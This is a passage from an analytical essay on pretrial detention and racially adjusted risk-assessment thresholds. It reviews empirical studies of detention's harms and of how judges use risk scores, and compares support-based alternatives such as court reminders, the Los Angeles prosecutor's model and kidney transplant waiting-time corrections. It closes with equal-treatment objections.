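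In *Distortion of Justice*, Megan Stevenson applied the same method to Philadelphia alone and found a smaller effect. Detention raised the chance of conviction by 6.2 percentage points, from an average of 49%, and again most of the increase came from guilty pleas by people who would otherwise have avoided conviction. The inclusion of Miami in the earlier study may explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that the method assumes a strict judge is stricter with every kind of defendant, which isn't true of a judge who is harsh on drug charges but lenient on theft. Detention does seem to make conviction more likely, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

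Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017), in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on the assignment of judges. They studied 380,689 misdemeanour cases in Harris County, where courts usually set bail by a schedule that starts at $500. They compared defendants who paid bail with defendants who stayed in jail but had the same bail, similar charges and similar records. The detained defendants were 25% more likely to be convicted and 43% more likely to get a jail sentence, and their jail sentences were nine days longer on average.

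Such a comparison could still miss factors like a supportive family that both pays the bail and hires a good lawyer. So Heaton and colleagues also used the timing of arrests, since defendants and their relatives can find bail money more easily at some times than at others, for reasons unrelated to the case. The results were very similar.

These findings show a harm that the risk tables leave out. A man charged with a misdemeanour may be able to go home the same day if he pleads guilty, but may wait weeks in jail if he pleads not guilty. If a court detains him because it wrongly predicts that he will offend, he may plead guilty to an offence he did not commit. Even a correct prediction can have this effect, because someone who would offend next month may still be innocent of the present charge.

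### Jobs and later offending

Detention also makes it harder to earn a living. In *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention*, Dobbie and Yang (2021) report from the Philadelphia and Miami data that detained defendants were nearly ten percentage points less likely to have a formal job afterwards. They also received less in unemployment insurance and in tax credits for low earners. Detention for as little as three days cost them an average of about $29,000 over a working life. Their average income in the year before arrest was only $4,524, so the loss equals more than six years' income. Dobbie and Yang caution that the estimates behind these figures are noisy.

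The likely reason is the conviction. In *Comments and Discussion* (2021), a response to the paper, the economist Conrad Miller describes a study of defendants who could avoid a conviction by completing probation. Their sentences were no lighter in practice than those of similar defendants with a conviction, but they did much better in the labour market. Miller suspects that employers avoid people with convictions partly for legal reasons. The law bars these people from some jobs, and an employer who hires one may be easier to sue if the employee later harms somebody.

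The evidence on later offending is more mixed than Zhang suggests. Zhang cites Dobbie and colleagues' study of Philadelphia and Miami to show that detained defendants are more likely to be rearrested after their cases end. But Dobbie and colleagues conclude that detention has no net effect on future crime, because people cannot commit offences outside jail while they are detained, which roughly cancels out the later increase. In Harris County, by contrast, Heaton and colleagues found that detention led to 30% more new felony charges and 20% more new misdemeanour charges within eighteen months.

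The Harris County study covers only misdemeanours, so detention may increase later crime more among people facing minor charges than among other defendants. A court has good grounds for counting later crime as a harm of detaining someone accused of shoplifting, but weaker grounds for doing so with defendants in general.

All the estimates based on the assignment of judges apply only to borderline defendants. In the same discussion as Miller, the economist Justin Wolfers objects that they cannot show what would happen if courts abolished cash bail, which would also release people whom every judge now detains. This is less of a problem for Zhang, because slightly lowering a score also affects mainly borderline cases. But the defendants judges disagree about are not always those near a tool's cut-off. Judges may disagree about a defendant because of how he behaves at the hearing, and nearly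 every judge may agree to detain a defendant just above the cut-off.

### Harms under Anderson's three roles

Anderson argues that people need basic capabilities in three roles, and Zhang sorts the harms of detention by these roles. The evidence of harm is much stronger for one role than for the other two.

| Role | Harm to the detained person | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human being | Assault, poor food, disease, mental illness, separation from children | Mostly descriptions of jails and comparisons between groups |
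| Participant in cooperative production | Lost work and benefits, a conviction that employers can see | Chance assignment of judges |
| Citizen | Difficulty voting, stigma | Reports of practical obstacles and studies of attitudes |

The physical dangers of jail are clear without economic research, and being attacked by another inmate is a serious harm whatever happens to a person's later earnings. It is harder to establish how much jail adds to problems such as mental illness, since many people already have them when they arrive. Jail also affects detainees' children. According to Dobbie and Yang, more than half of pretrial detainees have a child under eighteen.

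As for citizenship, people in jail awaiting trial usually keep the right to vote, but Zhang points out that they may be unable to get a registration form, an absentee ballot or information about deadlines. This harm seems the easiest to prevent without releasing anyone, since a county could bring ballots to the jail. The county could do little about stigma, which Zhang says can follow detention even without a conviction.

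Almost all of this also applies to white defendants, so the case for a racial adjustment still depends on how detention affects Black communities in particular.

### Does detention do more damage in Black communities?

Black defendants are detained more often. They made up 39% of misdemeanour defendants in Harris County but 46% of those detained. Across all the cases they examined there, Dobbie and Yang found that the county was 34% more likely to detain Black defendants than white ones with the same recorded characteristics. In Baltimore County, Maryland, the difference was close to zero. However, a higher rate of detention does not show that each detention does more harm. Where judges treat similar defendants differently, applying one rule to everyone would be enough to correct the unequal treatment.

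The same week in jail could do more harm to a Black defendant than to a white one if, for example, it leads to a conviction and employers hold convictions against Black applicants more. The sociologist Devah Pager tested how employers respond to a criminal record in *The Mark of a Criminal Record* (2003) by sending matched pairs of young men to apply for real jobs in Milwaukee. A record cut the share of white applicants whom employers called back from 34% to 17%, and the share of Black applicants from 14% to 5%. Black applicants therefore lost nearly two thirds of their chances and white applicants half, although the drop in percentage points was smaller for Black applicants (nine against seventeen) because discrimination had already reduced their chances.

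The right measure of harm depends on the theory of equality. If harm is measured by the number of jobs lost, the record hurt the white applicants more. On Anderson's theory, harm depends on whether a person still has real access to work, and a man who is called back by only one employer in twenty is much closer to having none. Pager's results therefore support Zhang's premise if Anderson's theory is accepted. However, they concern a drug felony and time in prison, and a few days in jail followed by a misdemeanour conviction may well do less damage.

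Zhang relies more on harm to neighbours. Dobbie and Yang provide the closest evidence on this, comparing changes in detention and economic conditions across counties between 2000 and 2010. In counties where the detention rate rose by ten percentage points more, the poverty rate rose by 1.41 points more and the employment rate fell by 2.06 points more. These links were typically stronger for groups such as working-age Black residents. Children in counties with high detention also tended to earn less as adults than children from similarly poor families elsewhere.

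This evidence is unusually relevant because it concerns pretrial detention and includes effects on other people, but it is weak evidence of causation. Miller points out that judges may set easier bail for defendants who have jobs, so high unemployment may lead to detention rather than the reverse. Counties that detain many people may also convict and imprison more of them. Dobbie and Yang themselves call the analysis exploratory.

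Zhang's argument requires each detention to do more damage where many people are already in jail. Even if detention does cause the poverty, the stronger link for Black residents would not show this, because the link may be stronger only because police arrest Black residents more often. A county is also too large to test the premise, since it can contain one neighbourhood where hardly anyone is in jail and another where residents from almost every street are.

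Studies of smaller areas mostly concern prison. Zhang quotes legal scholarship on the decline of churches and neighbourhood associations, but it describes adults moving between the neighbourhood and prison, where people serve long sentences after conviction. Hatzenbuehler and colleagues (2015) interviewed Detroit residents and found that depression and anxiety were more common in neighbourhoods that sent many people to prison, even among residents who had never been to prison. This is consistent with harm to neighbours, but poverty or crime that the researchers could not fully account for may also have contributed.

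*Coercive Mobility and Crime* (Clear, Rose and colleagues, 2003), a study of Tallahassee, Florida, offers more direct evidence on whether the damage increases. It found that moderate rates of prison admission were followed by lower crime the next year, but high rates were followed by higher crime. Its explanation, which is close to Zhang's, is that removing too many adults breaks up the relationships through which neighbours keep order. If this is right, each additional removal does more harm when more people are already gone. However, the study covers only one city and cannot rule out that the worst-off neighbourhoods differed in other ways.

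None of these neighbourhood studies shows what happens when a court holds a man for a week before trial. Zhang gives a range of 5 to 200 days for pretrial detention. A neighbourhood association may not notice a member's absence after five days, but it probably will after 200. Detention could also add to imprisonment by increasing convictions. In Philadelphia and Miami, however, nearly 70% of detained defendants served no further time, so for most of them any harm to neighbours would have to come from the detention itself or from the conviction.

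Zhang's premise is plausible, and the Tallahassee and Milwaukee findings give it some support. But nobody has established it for pretrial detention, and the evidence is strongest where detention is long or leads to prison. That would support a larger adjustment for defendants facing months in jail than for those who will be out within a week, whereas a flat reduction in scores would give both groups the same adjustment.

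### Violent rearrest and its victims

Zhang's case for accepting more offences depends on most of them being minor. Zhang uses a figure of 1% for the share of released defendants in Washington, D.C., who reoffended violently, which is at the low end. The Pretrial Justice Institute's *State of Pretrial Justice in America* (2017) reports that 2% of released defendants there were rearrested for violence before trial and 11% were rearrested for any offence. So about two in eleven of those rearrested were arrested for violence.

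This makes violence a small risk per defendant but a fairly large share of the offending. In the last section's example of 1,000 defendants, the more lenient threshold led to 70 more offences. If two in eleven of those were violent, the court would be accepting about 13 more violent offences for 200 fewer detentions. That could be a reasonable decision, but the court could not claim that the additional offences would all be minor.

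Washington is an unusual source of figures because a well-funded federal agency supervises released defendants there. Rearrest figures also omit violent offences that the police never solve. However, there is little sign that violence has surged in other places that use risk tools. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* summarises several evaluations, some of which found no effect on pretrial misconduct, while others found small increases in nonviolent rearrests.

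Black Americans are the victims of a large share of serious violence. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, they were killed in homicides at about six times the rate of white Americans in 2023. Most violence is between people of the same race. In the Bureau's national survey for 2018, Black victims identified the offender as Black in about 70% of violent incidents. So if courts release more Black defendants and some commit violent offences, most of the victims will probably be Black.

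These figures show that violence is more common in Black communities, but not whether each assault does more damage there. They therefore don't show whether disadvantage increases the harm of crime as much as it increases the harm of detention, and an affirmative threshold depends on the answer.

### What judges do with a score

Zhang assumes for simplicity that the algorithm's decision is final, but acknowledges in a note that judges decide in practice and that this makes a difference. Experience in Kentucky and Wisconsin suggests that the difference can be large.

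In 2011 Kentucky passed a law requiring judges to consider a risk score. The law made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, and required judges to give a reason for anything stricter. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Stevenson examined more than a million cases and found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

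Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that the racial gap in release without money bail widened after the same law took effect. This was mainly because judges in whiter counties followed the new default more often than judges in counties with more Black defendants. Within courts, judges also overrode the default more often for Black defendants of moderate risk than for similar white defendants.

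Kentucky judges were most inclined to ignore the recommendation for Black defendants rated moderate risk. This is a serious problem for an affirmative tool, which would move Black defendants from high risk to moderate.

Evidence from Virginia is mixed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes an experiment that gave a risk tool to randomly chosen pretrial agencies in the state. Defendants there were 60% more likely to be released than under the old system, with no apparent increase in crime before trial. So a tool can change outcomes when its users are willing to act on it.

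In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a different stage, felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high risk scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk because of their age. The judges apparently thought that young people were less to blame. In effect, they made their own affirmative adjustment for youth without any change to the algorithm.

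The best test of whether scores influence bail decisions is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The court official deciding on bail received the PSA report in a randomly chosen set of cases, so the cases with and without a report involved similar people. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that providing the report had little overall effect on decisions or on defendants' later behaviour, and no clear effect on racial differences.

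A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), examined whether the report made decisions more accurate. The researchers counted it as a mistake to require cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or to release on a signature someone who then got into trouble. The report did not reduce these mistakes. Following the PSA's recommendations automatically would have caused more, because the tool recommended cash bail too often, especially for non-white defendants.

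The trial gives Zhang some support, because it suggests that the PSA's recommendations in Dane County were too harsh on non-white defendants. That is a reason to change them. But the report had so little influence on decisions that changing the recommendations might not get many more people released.

The more lenient threshold in the last section changed the recommendation for 200 defendants, each with a 35% risk of reoffending. If the tool's decision were final, all 200 would be released and 70 would reoffend. As a rough illustration, suppose instead that judges release half of such defendants when the tool recommends detention and 60% when it recommends release. The new threshold would lead them to release only 20 more people, of whom 7 would reoffend. Both figures are a tenth of what the designer expected. If judges follow favourable recommendations less often for Black defendants, as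 in Kentucky, they would release even fewer.

Lowering the scores further to make up for this would be risky. If judges later started following the tool, the court would release far more people than anyone intended. It would be safer to measure how judges respond to a small change, ideally in a trial like Dane County's, before making a larger one.

Defendants recommended for release can also remain in jail because they can't afford bail. Among felony defendants in the 75 largest American counties who had to pay bail in 2009, 46.9% stayed in jail until their case ended, according to Dobbie and Yang. In Harris County, Heaton and colleagues found that courts detained about 30% of misdemeanour defendants from the wealthiest postcodes and 60% to 70% of those from the poorest. If a judge responds to a lower risk score only by cutting bail from $2,000 to $1,000, a defendant with no savings stays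 in jail.

The coalition that the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights brought together proposes using favourable scores to release most defendants automatically, without money bail. Everyone else would get a full hearing with a lawyer, and judges would not need to see the unfavourable scores. A lower score would then release some Black defendants with no judge to override it, so Zhang's assumption that the algorithm's decision is final would hold for them. The others would lose nothing, because a judge would still have to find specific reasons to detain them.

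## Giving help instead of lowering scores

A court can leave every defendant's score alone and respond differently to high scores. Suppose a tool puts a Black man's risk at 45%. Zhang would lower the score so that the court sends him home. Alternatively, the court could keep the score at 45% and help him find housing, treatment or a way of getting to his hearings.

If the help is useful, a high score becomes an advantage, which reverses much of the argument about errors. A false positive now gets help he could have managed without, so the person with a complaint is the false negative, who needed help and got none. Heavy policing of a Black neighbourhood moves its residents up the list for help instead of towards jail. A court should therefore not use Zhang's lowered scores to allocate help, because subtracting seven points would move Black defendants down that list. If it wants to give help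 and also reduce detention, it can keep the scores as they are and raise the cut-off for detention.

### Support as the response to risk

In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), Mayson proposes making support the default response to risk throughout criminal justice. Mayson distinguishes risk from blame, which is a moral judgement about what someone has done and can justify punishment. Risk is an estimate of what may happen, and a victim of circumstances can be as risky as a ruthless criminal, so a risk estimate cannot justify condemning anyone. Mayson concludes that the only question it raises is which response would prevent the most harm with the least burden on the person and the public.

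Restraint often does badly on that test. Disadvantage produces much of the risk these tools measure, and restraining people with high scores adds to that disadvantage. Mayson also finds the evidence for electronic monitoring weak, and cites studies suggesting that sex-offender registers may do more harm than good.

In a bail hearing, the judge or a caseworker would ask a high-risk defendant what he needs in order to come back to court and stay out of trouble. The shoplifter in the earlier example, who had missed a hearing, might need drug treatment or his driving licence back. The court could also decide his case sooner, leaving less time for him to miss another hearing or be arrested again. Many pretrial laws already require judges to choose the least restrictive condition that will work, and Mayson points out that offering help restricts people less than monitoring them.

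One objection is that the same argument might rule out all punishment, since disadvantage also contributes to crimes that people have already committed. Mayson replies that punishment has other purposes, such as expressing condemnation, which can justify some coercion, whereas the only purpose of managing risk is to prevent harm. Another objection is that some people are too dangerous to release with only an offer of help. Mayson agrees and would allow detention for the few who pose an acute threat to an identifiable person or group. That exception seems necessary, but courts would have to decide who falls under it.

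The formula for the detention threshold can show how good the help has to be. In the earlier example a detention did 30 units of harm ($D$) and an offence did 100 ($V$), so the court detained anyone whose risk ($r$) was above 30%. Now suppose help costs $c$ units and cuts a defendant's risk by a fraction $e$. Releasing him with help does less harm than detaining him when

$$r(1-e)V + c < D, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad r < \frac{D-c}{(1-e)V}$$

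If help costs 2 units and cuts risk by 40%, the threshold rises from 30% to about 47%. The court then releases the man with a 45% risk, and any white man with the same score. If the help cuts risk by only 20%, the threshold is 35% and both men stay in jail. So help can replace a racial adjustment in some cases, but only where it has a fairly large effect.

Mayson's examples are encouraging, but they don't establish how large the effect is. A federal court in eastern Pennsylvania runs a programme for people leaving prison with a medium or high risk of violent reoffending. Volunteers and officials help them with housing, jobs and old traffic fines. Over eleven years, 15% of participants were rearrested or had their parole revoked, compared with 35.8% of similar people outside the programme. Mayson, who once volunteered there, calls the two groups similarly situated. But people who join may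 be more determined to stay out of trouble, which would explain part of the gap.

New York City's Supervised Release programme is closer to bail, because it takes defendants who would otherwise have stayed in jail. Caseworkers refer them to voluntary services and remind them of court dates. In the third quarter of 2018, appearance rates ranged from 85% to 92% across the five boroughs, and at least 90% of participants in each borough avoided a felony rearrest. The figures have no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have done equally well without help.

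### Changing what surrounds the decision

Green would go further than changing the response to a score. He argues that decisions like bail are so damaging because an oppressed group is more likely to have the trait that counts against people, and because the decision punishes those who have it. He proposes a reform for each of these conditions. His "relational response", which draws on Anderson and Minow, reduces the difference between groups before anyone reaches court. His "structural response", which draws on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's work on opportunity, reduces what people lose when a court judges them to be high risk.

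Green's method has three steps: diagnose the inequality, choose reforms that address it, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help. In the pretrial case, he argues that racial hierarchy has left Black defendants with a higher risk of reoffending, and that detention adds to their disadvantage. The relational reforms include better access to education, welfare and affordable housing, and he cites research showing that each reduces crime. He would also decriminalise conduct that legislators made criminal to subjugate minorities.

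Green proposes structural reforms that would detain fewer people at every level of risk, offer support as Mayson suggests, and limit the damage detention does to people's jobs and trials. He reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending.

Algorithms have a supporting role in this approach, and they don't have to predict whether a particular defendant is dangerous. Several states use them to clear old criminal records faster, which probably benefits poor and minority residents most. Other algorithms have widened access to welfare and housing, and statistical analysis of police stops has helped campaigners challenge stop-and-frisk.

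Green presents his approach as an escape from the impossibility of fairness, the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. The relational response would resolve this conflict if it ever made groups reoffend at the same rate, but that could take decades, and judges have to decide cases now. The structural response works sooner, but it does not remove the conflict. It only makes a bad score less harmful. If a court has 50 places on a support programme and 300 high-risk defendants, unequal error rates still affect who goes without.

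### Choosing 150 people in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office, which prosecutes misdemeanours, faced this kind of shortage. It had set up a unit to help people who were repeatedly charged with minor offences, many of whom had problems such as addiction or homelessness. The staff wanted to prepare a plan for each person in advance, such as treatment instead of an ordinary sentence, for prosecutors to use if the person was charged again. They could manage perhaps 150 plans at a time.

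Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, describe the model they built to choose the 150. It estimated who would have a new case or jail booking within six months, out of 415,614 people who had already had more than one. In the first half of 2017, 4.4% of these people had a new case or booking, compared with 109 (73%) of the 150 with the highest scores. The researchers then tested the model on data from the second half of the year, which they had not had when they built it, and 104 of the 150 (69%) had a new case or booking.

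A plan takes effect only if the person it covers returns, so a false positive wastes staff time but does that person little harm. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore judged fairness by recall, the share of returning people who were on the list (one minus the false negative rate). Recall was similar for Black and white people but clearly lower for Hispanic people.

The remedy was to set a different cut-off for each group. One version reached an equal share of the people who returned in each group, and the other reached a larger share in groups whose members returned more often. The list had to grow by about half to keep everyone who was originally on it.

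| Aim | People on the list | White recall | Hispanic recall | Black recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal recall | 218 | 0.81% | 0.81% | 0.81% |
| Recall in proportion to need | 228 | 0.66% | 0.80% | 1.04% |

The office could also keep the list at 150 and give some places to people with slightly lower scores. With either version, about 71% of those on the list were then returning people instead of 73%, or roughly three fewer people.

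Both versions use race, but only the second, proportional one is affirmative in Zhang's sense. It gives extra help to the groups that return most often, in the hope of closing the gap over time. With 150 places, equalising recall for the sake of fairness would have given help to fewer Black residents than ranking everyone by score, while the proportional version would have helped about as many as ranking by score.

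Mayson, who opposes race-specific thresholds, would want people with equal scores to be treated equally here too. Rodolfa and colleagues reply that the conflict is unavoidable. An office that chose a less accurate but more equitable model would also pass over some people whom the more accurate model ranked higher, and nobody would notice, whereas separate cut-offs at least make the choice visible.

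In Anderson's terms, the plans protect access to shelter and medical care, and they may keep people out of jail and in work. But the study tested only the predictions. The researchers assumed that the plans would benefit people, recommended testing this regularly, and reported that the office was still putting the system into use. Those 109 people were also only 0.6% of the 18,374 who returned in that half-year, so doubling the list would help every group more than any way of dividing it.

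### Getting people to court

Cheaper help doesn't have to be rationed. When a defendant misses a court date, the judge can issue a bench warrant for the police to arrest him the next time they meet him. He may then spend time in jail without being accused of a new crime. Some people miss court deliberately, but others forget or can't get there.

*Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of text message reminders with 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to receive reminders seven days, three days and one day before each hearing, in English, Spanish or Vietnamese.

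| Outcome | No reminders | Reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant at the first court date | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| Any warrant during the trial | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Jail because of a missed date | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The messages cost about 60 cents per defendant per case. On these figures, the office keeps one client out of jail for roughly every 70 it reminds, at a cost of about $43. The estimate is imprecise, since the true reduction in jailing could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.6 percentage points.

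Five earlier randomised trials had mixed results. The two largest, with 20,234 and 30,870 defendants, found that reminders cut missed appearances by 26% and 39%. Two others found smaller reductions that could have been due to chance, and the smallest, with 946 defendants, found slightly more warrants among people who got messages. Only one of the five looked at jail, and it found no clear effect. The evidence that reminders get people to court is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that they keep people out of jail comes mainly from Santa Clara.

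Reminders help people keep their liberty, jobs and home lives without using group membership, and they can still narrow racial gaps. Suppose courts jail 10% of one group and 5% of another for missed court dates, and reminders cut both figures by a fifth. The gap falls from five percentage points to four, although the first group is still twice as likely to go to jail. Reminders may also help after a later arrest. The shoplifter's recent missed hearing added points on the Public Safety Assessment, so a text message might have kept his scores down without any change to the scoring.

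Reminding defendants of their court dates can make existing risk scores inaccurate. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that developers trained many risk tools on defendants who got no reminders, so the tools may overestimate the chance that a reminded defendant will miss court. A court that starts sending reminders should also update its tool.

A message doesn't help someone who has no working phone or nobody to look after the children. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) studied free rides for people who cannot get to the courthouse. They used records of 22,283 cases from the same county, but the programme was hypothetical. They assumed that rides cost $5 per mile between home and court and that everyone who got one would attend.

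They did not simply offer rides to the people most likely to miss court. A man who is avoiding the judge may have a 60% chance of missing his hearing and no use for a ride. A woman may have a 25% chance of missing hers only because she has no car, and a ride would solve that. This is a problem for Mayson's proposal because a high risk score may be a poor guide to who would benefit from help.

A rule that directs money to where each dollar produces the most court appearances favours people who live near the courthouse. Suppose a ride costs $10 for a client who lives nearby and raises her chance of attending by 10 percentage points, while a ride for a client further away costs $30 and raises her chance by 24 points. The first client gets the ride because her gain per dollar is higher, although the second would gain more than twice as much. Vietnamese residents of Santa Clara tend to live further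 from the courthouse. With a budget of $80,000, average spending under this rule would be $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues let officials state how much they mind such a gap. In their simulation, the computer looked for the allocation that maximised

$$A - \lambda \sum_g |s_g - s|$$

where $A$ is the share of clients who attend, $s_g$ is average spending on group $g$, and $s$ is average spending on everyone. A larger $\lambda$ means a stronger preference for equal spending. They set it to 0.004, which treats a $1 gap for one group as being as bad as losing four appearances per 1,000 clients. With an average budget of $5 a head, one of their methods then spent $3.79 on each Vietnamese client instead of $2.81.

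The formula uses ethnicity, but its target is an equal share for every group. Officials could set a higher target for a group they wanted to favour. They could also give more weight to court appearances by people whom the police stop often, since an open warrant is more likely to put them in jail. That would address some of Zhang's concern about unequal harm without using race.

In a small survey of 136 Americans, a large majority would accept fewer court appearances overall to give more rides to Black clients who lived further away. The researchers also suggest that judges issue fewer warrants for missed dates, which would send fewer people to jail and needs no formula. The court could still send reminders to keep attendance up.

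### Giving back lost waiting time

Help can also repair an earlier mistake. American doctors use a formula to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work, and for many years it took race into account. According to SRTR (2024), the national registry of transplant patients, it gave Black patients a higher estimate, meaning healthier kidneys, than other patients with the same blood test result, age and sex. Patients could start building up waiting time for a transplant once their estimate fell to 20, so a Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 19 might get 22 and have to become sicker before his waiting time began.

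The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for distributing donated organs, banned these formulas in July 2022. The ban did not help people who had already lost waiting time, so OPTN added a second rule, in force since January 2023, requiring hospitals to find those patients and backdate their waiting time.

The correction uses race because the error came from a racial adjustment. Black patients qualify only if they have a record of a kidney function estimate above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the adjustment (OPTN, 2025). Their waiting time then runs from the date of that test, so a man who had the test in March 2019 and joined the list in March 2021 gets two years back. Giving every Black patient the same bonus would have been simpler, but some would have received more time than they had lost and others less.

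More than 21,000 candidates had received extra waiting-time credit by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years, according to epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026). The figure comes from a study of 181,314 candidates, which HealthDay (2026) describes as quasi-experimental, meaning that candidates were not randomly assigned. The study found 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, at least in the short term. Access to a transplant affects these patients' capability for health, and often for life.

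Kidneys are scarce, so a patient who moves up the list moves ahead of someone else. A specialist quoted by ConsultantLive says that transplants for people of other races did not fall. Even if some of those patients waited longer, they would have lost only an advantage that the faulty formula had given them. The same specialist warns that getting onto the list remains the harder problem, though OPTN (2024) found that Black patients' chances of joining it had improved two years after the ban.

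The rule is still in force, and hospitals must check every candidate registered with them. Some patients want more than their waiting time back and have brought a proposed class action over the old adjustment. Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports that the organisation behind the network has asked a court to dismiss it. Elsewhere in medicine, KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions giving up race-based tools.

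Courts would find this kind of repair hard to copy. A hospital can take an old blood test and run the formula again without race, but nobody can work out how many times a man would have been arrested in his twenties if the police had patrolled every neighbourhood equally. To correct his record, a court would have to use averages for his group or neighbourhood, which will be wrong for many of the people in it.

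### When help becomes surveillance

Support from a court or a prosecutor can become another way of watching people. Mayson gives the example of "focused deterrence", in which police pick out the few people most likely to be involved in violence, as offenders or as victims. The police are supposed to offer them social support and threaten heavier punishment for even minor offences. Mayson warns that the support tends to disappear. Most police officers and prosecutors are not trained as social workers, and many of them see people as either good guys or bad guys.

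The Los Angeles list of the 150 people most likely to return carries a similar danger, because a less sympathetic City Attorney could use it to seek harsher sentences. Rodolfa and colleagues acknowledge the risks of misuse and stigma. Their main safeguard is that the office acts only when someone has a new case, and does not contact people to say that the model has flagged them. This spares people some embarrassment, but it also prevents them from objecting to being on the list.

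Compulsory help gives people new requirements that they can fail to meet. If a judge orders a man to attend counselling and he misses two sessions, he may go to jail for something that is not a crime. Even the supportive court in Pennsylvania can impose sanctions, and New York's programme requires regular check-ins alongside its voluntary services. A programme may also take in people whom a judge would otherwise have released without conditions, which adds control without preventing any detention.

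The best reply is to let people refuse. The Santa Clara reminders came from the public defender, whose job is to take the client's side, and anyone could opt out. Only 107 of 2,898 clients did, and 57 of those said that the office had the wrong number. Treatment and housing support ask much more of people than a text message does, so more would probably refuse. A judge might then hold the refusal against a defendant, which would make the offer effectively compulsory. To prevent this, a court could decide on release first and have someone outside the prosecution offer help afterwards. But this would not work for people who are safe enough to release only with help, such as the man with a 45% risk. The court has to make his release depend on accepting help, and the most it can do is keep the conditions few and the penalties for breaking them light.

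## Objections from equal treatment, and the replies

A court will still detain some people however much help it offers, so it has to decide whether to use the same cut-off for everyone. Some objections to a more lenient cut-off for Black defendants rest on formal equality and will not persuade anyone who judges a rule by its results. Other objections are that the adjustment could hurt Black communities, which should trouble even people committed to substantive equality.

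### Equal risk and equal treatment

Mayson argues that two people with the same risk should get the same risk classification, whatever their race. What makes two cases alike depends on the purpose of the decision. In hiring, for example, two applicants are alike if they have the same skills and experience. The purpose of a risk assessment is to state risk, so two defendants are alike if they have the same risk. If a court labels white defendants high risk from 15% and Black defendants from 25%, a man with a 20% risk is labelled high risk only if he is white, and the label no longer reliably describes risk. Mayson calls a single threshold the "sine qua non" of risk assessment.

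Mayson rejects the idea behind equal error rates, that people should be treated as alike if they go on to behave the same way. A court doesn't know how someone will behave when it makes a prediction, so it can't base the prediction on that.

The argument is convincing about the estimate of risk, but less so about the decision to detain. Mayson separates the two, and accepts that algorithms which hand out a benefit or a burden may need a different standard of equality. Detention is a burden, and a court imposes it to prevent more harm than it causes. For that purpose, two men with a 20% risk are not alike if jailing one of them does more damage. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who make the best-known case for a single threshold, accept that detaining a mother who is her children's only carer arguably harms society more than detaining someone without children. Corbett-Davies and Goel also concede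 that a single threshold can be the wrong policy when effects on other people outweigh the immediate harms and benefits. Zhang's argument about neighbours concerns such effects. The earlier formula for the threshold includes them, and it is the same rule for everybody even when it produces different cut-offs.

The white man in the opening example might answer that his liberty is worth as much as the Black man's, and that having fewer neighbours in jail is no reason to jail *him*. On this view, equal treatment limits how a court may pursue its goals, so the court may not sacrifice equal treatment to advance them. Nachbar, in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), argues that discrimination law works this way, as a side constraint rather than a quantity to maximise. Zhang points out that courts already give up some safety for the sake of privacy and marriage, but this doesn't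 answer the white man, who is not asking for more safety.

This is the purest appeal to formal equality in the debate, and no evidence about neighbourhoods could refute it. But it is hard to hold consistently. Anyone who would send the mother home is also giving weight to harm to other people, and so needs a separate reason why *race* must never make the difference. Equal treatment also guarantees very little by itself. A court that jailed every defendant would treat similar people similarly, and *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) repeats Fleisher's point that a model which gives everyone the same result can still be clearly unfair.

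*The AI Fairness Myth* (2025) gives a weaker reply to the charge of reverse discrimination. It argues that apparently neutral algorithms pass on past bias, so preferential treatment is a corrective and not a favour. This defends an adjustment only as far as it makes up for past bias in the data. Zhang would keep favouring Black defendants even after the data were rid of that bias, and the white man is objecting to this further preference.

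### Humerick and the choice of error rates

Humerick's *Reprogramming Fairness* (2020) offers the most direct defence of affirmative action in sentencing algorithms. Judges in many American states consult risk scores when deciding the length of a sentence. Humerick accepts that COMPAS cannot meet both ProPublica's standard of equal error rates and Northpointe's standard, and chooses ProPublica's. In Broward County, COMPAS marked 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk. If it had made this error at the same rate as for white defendants, it would have marked 421. The difference of 384 people is about 10% of all the Black defendants in the data.

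To justify the choice, Humerick appeals to the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. The maxim fits bail better than sentencing, where a court has already convicted the defendant. It also has nothing to do with race. If one needless detention is as bad as ten missed offences, a court should detain only people whose risk $r$ satisfies

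$$r > 10(1-r), \quad \text{that is,} \quad r > \frac{10}{11} \approx 91\%$$

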